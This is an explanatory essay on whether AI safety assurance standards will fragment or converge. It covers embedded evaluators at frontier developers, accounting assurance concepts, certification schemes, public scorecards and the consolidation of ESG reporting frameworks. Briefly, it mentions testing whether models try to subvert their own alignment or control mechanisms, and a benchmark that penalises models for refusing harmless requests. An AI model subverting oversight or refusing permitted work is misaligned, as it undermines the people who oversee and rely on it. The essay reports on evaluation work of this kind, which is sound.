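# Will AI safety assurance standards fragment or converge, and does it matter?

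## What it means to assure an AI safety claim

In AI safety assurance, an independent party examines a claim about the safety of an AI system, or of the company behind it, so that others can rely on the claim. Most of these claims come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Customers, insurers, investors, regulators and the public need to rely on the claims, but few of them could check a model themselves. Assurance can take the form of audits, certificates, test results or ratings, which follow many different standards. The question is whether those standards will stay separate or merge, and whether merging them would help the people who rely on safety claims.

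In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reported that the company had begun to let a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, see much of what its own employees can see. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Once the work is done, either developer could truthfully call a model "independently assessed", but readers could not tell from those words whether both developers meant the same thing.

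They probably would not. METR has six people in Anthropic's offices and will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can redact in narrow categories but cannot veto, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). At OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research have four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). At least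 some of these terms are public, whereas developers typically grant access under custom contracts that outsiders rarely see, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants had a general standard for this kind of work before AI companies needed one. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, such as the capacity of a facility or a company's compliance with a law. It is still in force, and amendments from IAASB (2026) on the use of outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

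An assurance engagement needs at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the subject matter, which is the thing being examined. The practitioner gathers evidence about it, judges it against criteria and writes a conclusion. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report, and the responsible party may be one of them but not the only one. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks measurements another party has made, while in a direct engagement the practitioner does the measuring too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes nearly the same distinction for AI between "confirmatory" assessments, which check a developer's own work, and "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. Transluce's six weeks of work at OpenAI looks like a confirmatory assessment.

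Most of these parts are easy to find in a real AI case. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which gave the company's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Anthropic is the responsible party, METR is the practitioner, the public is the main intended user, and the argument is the subject matter. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence, which included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

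The criteria are harder to identify, because there is no established benchmark for how strong such an argument has to be. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague expectations do not qualify as criteria. More than one set of criteria can be suitable. In the board's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another measures it by repeat purchases within three months. Both measures are defensible, but they can give different results for the same firm.

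In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026), of the AI audit firm BABL AI, thinks that AI assurance mainly lacks criteria. Brown points out that nobody can audit the statement "the system is fair", but an auditor can check whether a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. Accountants can usually take such criteria from a recognised body, whereas most AI practitioners have to develop their own for each job and then judge whether they are suitable. Brown sells audits and so has an interest in the accountants' model, but the point about missing criteria does not depend on adopting that model.

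Independence also has more than one meaning. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should own no equity in the company it evaluates. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it model access and usage credits. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably fail the legal independence test for accountants, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. METR discloses those ties. They do not make its findings wrong, but METR has not claimed to be independent in the accountant's sense.

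Under the IAASB's framework, a practitioner may not issue a clean conclusion if they cannot get necessary evidence because a party to the engagement has restricted access to it. No comparable rule applies to AI assessors in general. Some negotiate a substitute, as Apollo Research did when OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

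An accountant's conclusion also provides one of two levels of assurance, which differ in engagement risk. This is the IAASB's term for the risk that the accountant reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, meaning wrong or incomplete enough to affect a user's decision. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the developer complied, in all material respects, with its safety policy". For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a negative statement that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the developer did not comply.

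The practitioner can't control how easy a claim is to get wrong or whether the company's internal checks catch an error, but can change the chance of missing the error too. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner assesses where misstatements could occur and designs procedures to respond to each risk. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner looks at the areas where a misstatement is likely, often by asking questions and analyzing the figures, and investigates further only if something seems wrong. Both levels require equally good criteria and use the same threshold for a material error. A shortage of evidence for reasonable assurance is not an acceptable reason to switch to limited assurance. Even reasonable assurance does not provide certainty, because the practitioner tests selectively and the evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive.

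EU law uses both levels. According to the accounting firm MHA, companies that report under the EU's sustainability directive need limited assurance. Brown notes that the Digital Services Act requires reasonable assurance for audits of very large online platforms.

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 4, they could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 the group placed the best existing practice at level 1 and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The embedded teams of autumn 2026 look like a step towards level 2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The four levels do not correspond to the accountants' two, because a higher AI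 Assurance Level also covers a wider subject matter.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation and rating

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Auditing and evaluating are different jobs, and the pledge allows either. Many policy writers use one phrase for the whole field. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, for example, uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover audits, certification, testing bodies and embedded assessors. The distinctions below are narrower than some authors' usage, but the rest of the argument depends on them.

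An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. Evaluators tend to specialise. In one case recorded in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer used nine outside testers for different risks, and none had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against this practice because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend as much on the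 company's procedures as on the model.

An **audit** is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims to determine whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. The Digital Services Act audits are an AI example because they cover the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission modelled them on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the large accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a risk management process. They had far less guidance on assessing how the algorithms behaved, and each firm developed its own criteria from the text of the law.

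**Certification** is a written statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. The main AI example is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, covering its policies, governance and risk processes. **Accreditation** is a recognised body's confirmation that a certifier or assessor is competent and impartial. Accreditation for frontier AI auditors is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with tiered credentials and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke them.

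A **rating** sums up a judgement on many matters as a grade or score, usually so that readers can compare companies. For example, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and OpenAI with strong external testing, and urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

In accounting, the IAASB's framework says that practitioners who report on work that is not assurance must avoid misusing the words "assurance", "audit" and "review". AI companies and their assessors can generally use whichever word they like.

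### Three documents about one model

The shared vocabulary can hide many differences. Suppose a developer called Larkfield releases a model called Tern. The model's launch page links to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a dangerous-capability test and a review of Larkfield's compliance with its own safety policy, each produced by a different outside body.

The certificate covers whether Larkfield, as an organisation, has a proper system for managing AI risk. The certifier read policies, interviewed managers and sampled the risk records, but nobody ran Tern. If Larkfield replaced Tern with a more dangerous model and followed the same procedures, the certificate could remain valid.

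The capability test measured what the model could do. Tern completed nine of twenty network-intrusion tasks, but someone still has to decide how many would be too many. The score depends on how hard the testers worked to draw out Tern's abilities and on whether its safeguards were active. It doesn't show whether a thief could steal the model.

In the compliance review, the reviewers checked whether Larkfield followed its own policy, which requires a test before every release and forbids releasing any model that completes more than twelve of the twenty tasks. They concluded that Larkfield complied, because it ran the test and Tern scored under the limit. If Larkfield had set the limit at six, releasing the same model would have been a breach. The review can still count as assurance, since the IAASB accepts a company's own code as criteria if the code is suitable. But the conclusion doesn't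 establish whether twelve was a safe limit.

All three documents can be accurate, and Larkfield can call any of them an independent safety assessment. They also go out of date at different speeds. If an update six weeks after launch raises Tern's score from nine to fourteen, the certificate remains valid, the test describes a model no longer on sale, and the review covers a period that has ended. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions fail.

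### Where the comparison with ESG comes from

Companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports cover matters such as carbon emissions, labour practices and business ethics. They are a useful comparison because companies could choose among several competing frameworks, and outside agencies rated the companies on the results. More than 90 per cent of the large US companies in the S&P 500 were publishing ESG reports by the early 2020s, but the quality varied considerably, according to *AI-Related Risk* (Witzel and Bhargava, 2023), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation.

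That paper is an early extended treatment of the link between ESG and AI, though not the first. Witzel and Bhargava cite a 2020 article by Silverman that suggested ESG to company boards as one way to look at AI risk, and frameworks that Sætra published in 2021 and 2022 for judging the ESG effects of AI. A new international board was about to consolidate the ESG standards, and Witzel and Bhargava wanted the resulting reports to include AI risks. They considered only risks that could hurt a firm's finances, which leaves out much of what a frontier safety claim is about.

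In *Human Rights and ESG Assessments* (2024), part of its report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also drew on ESG auditing, cautioning that evaluations using a variety of standards "may not immediately yield comparable or actionable results". It repeated an academic concern that ESG certificates could become "cheap talk" when it is unclear what the auditor is auditing. NTIA noted that ESG evaluators check a company's process and best efforts when they cannot measure an outcome, and suggested that AI evaluators might do the same. For Tern, that would mean relying on the certificate and the compliance review where no good capability test exists. But NTIA also observed that ESG auditing had become more standardised as stakeholders demanded clarity and governments required or rewarded better reporting.

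## The AI assurance schemes in use and how they differ

Over 524 companies were active in AI assurance in the United Kingdom in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The department estimated that the market was worth about £1.01 billion and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Independent assessors made up a fairly small part of the market, since companies that build or use AI also do assurance work themselves. Companies in the market use different assurance schemes, some of which overlap heavily while others share little beyond vocabulary.

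### Five ways in which schemes differ

Assurance schemes can differ in what they assess, the criteria and methods they use, who may do the assessing, and where the result is accepted.

A scheme may assess a company, a model or a product. One model can run inside thousands of products, each with its own instructions, tools and safeguards, so a finding about the model does not carry over to all of them. A customer-service agent built on Tern, the invented model from the previous section, might be safer than Tern alone because it cannot run code, but it might also be riskier because it can issue refunds.

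Assessors' criteria differ when they set different thresholds for the same thing, such as a limit of twelve network-intrusion tasks or a limit of six. Assessors who agree on the limit can still get different scores if their methods differ, for example if one gives Tern ten attempts at each task and the other gives it one.

Schemes differ in who may carry out the assessment. Some accept only accredited certifiers, others rely on a panel of academics, and a few let the company assess itself. They also differ in who recognizes the result, which may be a regulator in one country, the procurement department of one large buyer, or no specific organization.

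Fragmentation means that readers cannot directly compare the results of different schemes or accept one result in place of another. To judge whether Tern is safer than a rival model, a reader needs two results that match in what was assessed, the criteria and the method, but may not care who the assessors were as long as they were competent. A buyer who wants to accept one certificate in place of another also has to trust the assessor and needs permission from whoever required the certificate.

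Schemes can differ without being fragmented. A driving licence and a vehicle inspection have different criteria, methods and assessors, but nobody wants to merge them, because one is about the driver and the other is about the car. Differences become a problem when two schemes assess the same quality in the same kind of thing, and a reader can't tell whether different results come from the things assessed or from the schemes.

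### Schemes that assess companies

The best-known certificate for companies is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, published in December 2023. The company first decides which of its activities its AI management system will cover. It then has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any of them out. If the certifier is satisfied, it issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

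The same certificate can therefore cover very different things. One company may have certified its whole business and another only the team that runs its chatbot, and they may have picked different controls. A buyer comparing two certificates has to read the scope statements, and even then learns little about either company's models, as with Larkfield's certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006 is a companion standard for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems (ISO, 2025), and aims to support "competence, consistency and reliability" among certifiers (IEC, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, attributes the specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff to the newness of the market. An auditor experienced in factory quality systems may not know what to ask about training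 data.

ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB accredited the following May. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for certifiers, did not appear until July 2025, so the earliest accredited certifiers worked without it for about ten months. By September 2026 the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers, as Lagonsin reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026). Other countries have their own accreditation bodies, so this is not a world total. Figures on how many companies hold the certificate are harder to find than figures on certifiers.

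The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, covers many of the same topics, but NIST does not certify organisations against it. The framework has four functions: an organisation *governs* by setting policies and responsibilities, *maps* the context and risks of an AI system, *measures* those risks, and *manages* them by deciding what to do about each. NIST lists outcomes for the organisation to aim for under each function. There is no pass mark or auditor, so a company can declare for itself that it "aligns with" the framework. There is also no register of users, so it is not possible to count them.

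Although the framework offers no certificate, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) consider its treatment of testing before and after release the most explicit among the instruments they reviewed in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. They also note that it is guidance rather than an enforceable standard. Frontier developers also measure themselves against safety frameworks they wrote themselves, so each company adds another set of criteria.

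### Schemes that assess products and agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with some independence. Agents can browse the web and write and run code (Sigman, *What is AIUC-1?*, 2026), so they can do damage that a chatbot can't. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers a certification standard for agents, called AIUC-1, and also insures companies against their agents' failures.

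ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, counts 51 requirements in the standard, divided into six groups. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists five of the subjects as data privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks, and the sixth group covers accountability. The underlying controls that apply depend on what the agent can do, so an agent that only answers questions must meet fewer of them than one that moves money.

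For AIUC-1 certification, testers put the agent through thousands of simulated attacks and awkward requests, and an audit firm such as BSI or Sensiba examines the company's policies, processes and operational controls. The testers return every quarter, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that has listed AIUC-1 holders in its public registry of security assessments since June 2026. AIUC-1 therefore combines something like Tern's capability test with something like Larkfield's ISO certificate, but applies both to a single product.

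AIUC-1 differs from the ISO scheme in two ways. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, whereas ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. AIUC also revises its standard every quarter, as Sensiba points out, to keep up with new capabilities and incidents. Frequent revision is probably sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but it means that two agents certified nine months apart may have met different requirements under the same name.

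The AIUC-1 certificate is probably not yet routine, since companies can still claim to be the first in their category to have it. In November 2026 the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it was the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026), and ElevenLabs presents itself as the first certified voice AI company. Uptake may speed up now that AIUC has teamed up with the AICPA, the American accountants' body, on a joint certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

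In 2022 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a testing framework with free software that companies can use on their own AI systems. It covers eleven principles, including transparency, fairness and robustness. The company answers questions about its processes for some principles, citing documents as evidence, while the software runs technical tests for others, such as checking whether the system's error rates differ between groups of people. The company then receives a report, which doesn't give a pass or fail, and decides whether to share it.

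The original tests suited systems that sort or predict, such as a model that scores loan applications. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation, which now maintains the software, released a second toolkit, Moonshot, for products built on large language models. A year later the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and then opened a standing programme for further pairs. In the pilot, ready-made test data seldom fitted the product, because a tool that summarises medical records fails in different ways from one that answers bank customers. The testers had to build much of each test themselves. Some variation in testing methods between products therefore seems unavoidable, even if the standards converge.

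### Schemes that assess models

Government institutes test models directly, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Their staff choose the tasks, run the model and write a report. They focus on abilities that could matter for national security, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and on whether attackers can get around a model's safeguards. The British institute said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models in two years. Neither institute awards a certificate or sets a pass mark, and developers have mostly given access voluntarily. The British institute publishes Inspect, evaluation software that many other testers use. Shared software removes one source of variation, but two teams using Inspect can still pick different tasks and allow the model different numbers of attempts.

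Public benchmarks come closer to a common method, because anyone can put the same questions to every model and score the answers in the same way. The Future of Life Institute uses four of them for its index: HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, both from Stanford, TrustLLM, and a set from the Center for AI Safety. The four measure different things, though each could reasonably be called a "safety benchmark". AIR-Bench takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies, and checks whether the model declines requests that fall under them. HELM Safety combines several older tests, including one that marks a model down for refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The Center for AI Safety's set includes a test of honesty under pressure.

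If a developer makes its model much more cautious, the model's AIR-Bench score should rise and its score on the harmless requests in HELM Safety should fall. Both benchmarks measure real failures, answering harmful requests in one case and refusing harmless ones in the other. But a developer that reports only one of the two scores can choose whether its model appears to have improved or worsened.

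The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI look at both the companies and their models, so they don't fit neatly into either category. Their terms vary by assessor.

### Public scorecards of developers

Scorecards rank developers for readers who have no inside access. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

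Each expert weighs the indicators within a domain as they see fit, and the institute averages the experts' grades for each domain and then averages the domains. As a result, the four indicators on existential safety count for as much as the ten on information sharing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of As and Fs. Four of the nine companies didn't return the survey, and the institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. By the standards of the previous section, the index is a rating based mostly on public claims, not assurance of those claims.

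Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities check whether a developer discloses 100 specific things, such as the energy used in training or the names of outside evaluators. A company can score well by being open about a dangerous model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

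Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that transparency has deteriorated, and in some cases it clearly has. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the mean scores for the two years are hard to compare, even though they come from the same scheme, run largely by the same people. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index were new to it, and they averaged 21.5 on its figures. Without them the mean would have been about 49, so roughly half of the fall since 2024 comes from the change in the sample. The researchers also changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. Only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent in 2024, which probably lowered scores too, since companies that prepare their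 own reports tend to do better.

The two scorecards overlap on openness, one of the Future of Life Institute's six domains, but they rank DeepSeek and xAI in opposite orders. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D and DeepSeek a D-, while the transparency index gave xAI 14 and DeepSeek 32. The reversal may not mean much, because the gap between D and D- is small and the evidence for the two scorecards dates from about half a year apart. The different criteria could be enough to explain it, though. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for signing voluntary commitments and engaging with regulation, while the transparency index mainly rewards technical and commercial detail.

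Other scorecards are more directly linked. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks developers' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence to assess the same frameworks, but its own experts assign the grades. If the two rankings differ, the cause is more likely to be the judges than the facts. Volunteer scorecards are also not always maintained. As of July 2026, AI Lab Watch, an earlier site that graded the leading labs, had not been updated since September 2025.

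### Which schemes produce a signal that buyers notice

The schemes differ in what they examine, but they can also be compared by how useful their results are. In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten instruments as strong, partial or none on seven properties: evidence of real-world impact, measurement, independent assurance, coverage of the system's whole life, market signal, credibility, and legitimacy with the people affected. They define a market signal as a result that buyers, regulators and the public can recognise and act on. The ratings for independent assurance and market signal show the pattern most clearly.

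| Instrument | Independent assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | None |
| OECD AI principles and due diligence guidance | Partial | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Partial |
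| IEEE CertifAIEd | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Strong | Strong |
| Companies' own responsible-AI tools | None | None |

Six of the ten instruments have no market signal, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for consumers, has a strong one. Good assurance does not seem to be enough to produce a strong signal, since ISO/IEC 42001 gets the top rating for assurance and the bottom one for signalling. No instrument is strong on impact, because none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

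I would not put much weight on the individual ratings. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, is arguing for a new kind of certification, and gaps in the existing schemes help its case. "None" also seems harsh for ISO/IEC 42001, given that Lagonsin describes rising demand among Australian firms for outside proof that their AI is under control. The table also leaves out AI Verify, the government institutes and AIUC-1, whose makers designed its trustmark to catch buyers' attention. A better test would be to ask buyers which results have changed a purchase. Still, the broad finding is plausible, because most of these instruments began as tools for managing risk inside an organisation, not for helping an outsider choose between two products.

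### Harmless variety and real fragmentation

Much of this variety is harmless. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, AIUC-1 covers a particular agent, and HELM Safety covers a model's answers to fixed questions. A careful buyer might want all three, and merging them would lose information. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't compete with any of these schemes because it governs the certifiers. The transparency index and the government institutes' hacking tests can also coexist, because a company's openness is separate from its model's abilities.

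Having many schemes amounts to fragmentation only where they assess the same thing. For companies, the clearest case is risk management. One supplier sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, another declares that it follows the NIST framework, and the buyer has to decide whether audited risk management with a narrow scope is better than unaudited risk management that covers the whole firm. For products, AIUC-1, AI Verify, IEEE CertifAIEd and the Swiss Digital Trust Label all address whether an AI product deserves trust, but they use different criteria and assessors. Competition among them is limited because AIUC-1 is for business agents and the Digital Trust Label is for consumers, but a company that sells one chatbot to both markets could face several of them. For models, the four safety benchmarks overlap, and so do tests of the same dangerous ability by different institutes and private evaluators.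 The scorecards overlap on openness and the quality of safety frameworks.

Counting standards understates fragmentation, because assurance can also vary within a single scheme. Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can cover different parts of a business, and two AIUC-1 certificates can rest on different quarterly versions. The transparency index changed its criteria between 2024 and 2025.

Whether two schemes are interchangeable depends partly on who reads the certificates. An auditor treats ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates as evidence of different things. But if a hospital's procurement form has one box marked "AI safety certification", a supplier can send whichever certificate was easier to get.

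## How ESG reporting standards multiplied and then consolidated

In the 2010s, two oil companies could each follow a recognised ESG standard and still publish reports that covered different topics for different readers. Six frameworks shaped most of this reporting. Each had a sensible reason to exist, and those reasons help explain why four later consolidated and two did not.

### Six frameworks for different readers

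The oldest framework, the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), was a response to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. CERES, a coalition promoting environmental responsibility in business, and the Tellus Institute, a research group, founded it in 1997 to hold companies to account for environmental damage. GRI soon added social and economic topics and published its first guidelines in 2000. About 100 large companies used them by 2002, and more than 10,000 organisations a year have reported with GRI's standards since 2020, according to GRI's *25 years as the catalyst for a sustainable future* (2022). GRI writes its standards for anyone a company affects, including employees, neighbours and campaigners, so they cover what the company does to the outside world.

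Many investors had a narrower question about how climate change might affect the companies they owned. The Carbon Disclosure Project (now CDP) began in 2000 and put that question to companies on investors' behalf. In May 2002, a group of 35 investors with more than $4 trillion in assets asked the world's 500 largest listed companies for climate information, and 72 per cent responded (Dickinson, 2003, *Carbon Disclosure Project*).

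Directors and auditors usually check figures in a company's annual report more carefully than answers to a questionnaire, which sit outside it. CDP and seven other organisations therefore founded the Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) in 2007 to bring climate information into the annual report, according to IAS Plus' *Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB)*. The CDSB later said the aim was to turn CDP's work into standards as good as those of financial accounting.

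The International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC) started in 2010 with a different complaint, that companies described their finances and their sustainability as if the two were unrelated. Its framework explained how to cover both in one account of how the company creates value, but prescribed few specific measurements.

The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) supplied many of them. Jean Rogers, an environmental engineer, launched it in 2011, when US securities rules required companies to disclose "material" risks but did not specify whether water shortages or labour practices counted. *Beyond the Brussels Effect* (Gadinis and Fregoni, 2025) describes how SASB copied the structure of the board that sets American accounting standards and wrote separate standards for 77 industries. Two mines that use SASB should therefore report on the same topics, while a bank reports on different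 ones.

The sixth framework came from financial regulators. The Financial Stability Board, through which G20 regulators coordinate, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015 because it was concerned that market participants could not tell how much climate risk companies and banks carried. The task force published recommendations in 2017 under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

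Each framework filled a gap left by earlier ones, but a company with several kinds of reader could end up using most of them. GRI's *A powerful interim step towards a single, coherent global set* (2020) reported that companies wanted less complexity and less overlap "more than anything". In *Global Sustainability Reporting Standards*, Samans cites a 2018 survey in which 84 per cent of investors often left non-financial information out of their decisions because they could not compare it across companies and outsiders had checked too little of it. Samans had a stake in the remedy, since he proposed the CDSB and later chaired it, but he did not conduct the survey.

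Governments were also adding their own rules. Samans counts 35 mandatory requirements for ESG and sustainability reporting worldwide in 2006 and about 350 in 2020. Many covered a single sector or topic, so the total overstates how many competed directly with each other.

### Single and double materiality

The deepest disagreement among the frameworks was about materiality, the test of which information matters enough to report.

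Suppose a drinks company called Brackwater runs forty bottling plants. One of them earns 1 per cent of the company's revenue and pumps groundwater in a dry farming valley. This lowers the water table, so several hundred farmers have to dig deeper wells or give up farming. The law does not require Brackwater to compensate them.

Under *financial materiality*, also called single materiality, Brackwater reports what could affect investors' decisions. In the international standard that now uses this test, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence investors, lenders and other creditors. Brackwater could lose the whole plant without much effect on its value, so it can probably leave the farmers out of its report.

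Under *impact materiality*, which GRI uses, Brackwater has to report the falling water table because it seriously harms people and the environment, regardless of the effect on profits. The EU applies *double materiality*, under which a company reports any topic that passes either the impact test or the financial one. Brackwater would report the farmers' losses because of the harm. It would also report a forecast drought that threatened twenty of its other plants because of the financial risk, even if it had not caused the drought.

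A topic can move from one category to the other. If the regional government charged heavily for groundwater in every valley where Brackwater operates, the company's water use would become a financial matter. Five of the standard setters called this "dynamic materiality" in 2020. Such shifts support the view that a financial test will eventually cover serious harms, since these tend to provoke laws, lawsuits or boycotts. But some harms never affect a company's accounts. If the farmers are poor and the law stays as it is, Brackwater could keep pumping for decades without owing anyone money.

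Companies, investors and regulators already know the financial test from accounting, and it costs less to apply. Rogers believed that mainstream American investors would ignore sustainability in any other form. Critics object that the test pushes communities and ecosystems aside.

An AI standard would have to settle the same question. If criminals used Tern to break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm. A report that covered only risks to Larkfield's investors could omit that danger unless lawsuits or lost customers seemed likely.

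### From a joint statement to a single board

By 2019, some of the most powerful users of ESG reports wanted fewer standards. BlackRock and State Street, two of the world's largest asset managers, publicly told companies to disclose their sustainability risks and asked them to use SASB's standards. BlackRock also asked for reports that followed the TCFD's recommendations. The investors could not merge the standard setters, but they could give companies a reason to prefer some standards. By Samans's count, the number of companies using SASB rose from roughly 500 in 2020 to 2,500 in 2023.

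In December 2019 Accountancy Europe, which represents about a million accountants, proposed a new standards board under the IFRS Foundation, the body that oversees international accounting standards. In 2020 the four biggest accounting firms helped a World Economic Forum council of around 120 large companies choose 21 common metrics from existing standards. This showed that companies in very different industries could agree on a core set of metrics, though a fairly small one.

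The EU increased the pressure in early 2020, when the European Commission began developing its own reporting standards. Samans thinks this created a sense of urgency among large companies and investors, who generally preferred one international system because they operated across many borders.

In September 2020, five of the six framework bodies (CDP, CDSB, GRI, IIRC and SASB) published a joint plan, the *Statement of Intent to Work Together Towards Comprehensive Corporate Reporting*. The World Economic Forum, Deloitte and a forum called the Impact Management Project had brokered the talks. The five described their work as nested. GRI's standards covered all of a company's significant effects on the world, while SASB and the CDSB picked out the part that mattered for the company's value. The IIRC's framework connected that part to the financial accounts, and CDP's platform collected data.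 Under the plan, a company would gather information on each topic once and pass the relevant parts on to different readers.

The statement left every standard in place and kept both tests of materiality, treating them as separate "building blocks" that governments could require at different speeds. This probably made the later mergers easier, because it presented the investor-focused standards as parts of one system that could be combined without GRI's agreement on everything else.

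SASB and the IIRC merged first, in 2021, to form the Value Reporting Foundation. Their work was complementary, since SASB had detailed metrics and the IIRC had a structure for the surrounding narrative.

The IFRS Foundation had meanwhile asked the public whether it should set sustainability standards, and most responses were supportive. Unlike the six frameworks, a new board there would start with regulators who knew how to write the foundation's texts into national law, because more than 140 jurisdictions already used its accounting standards.

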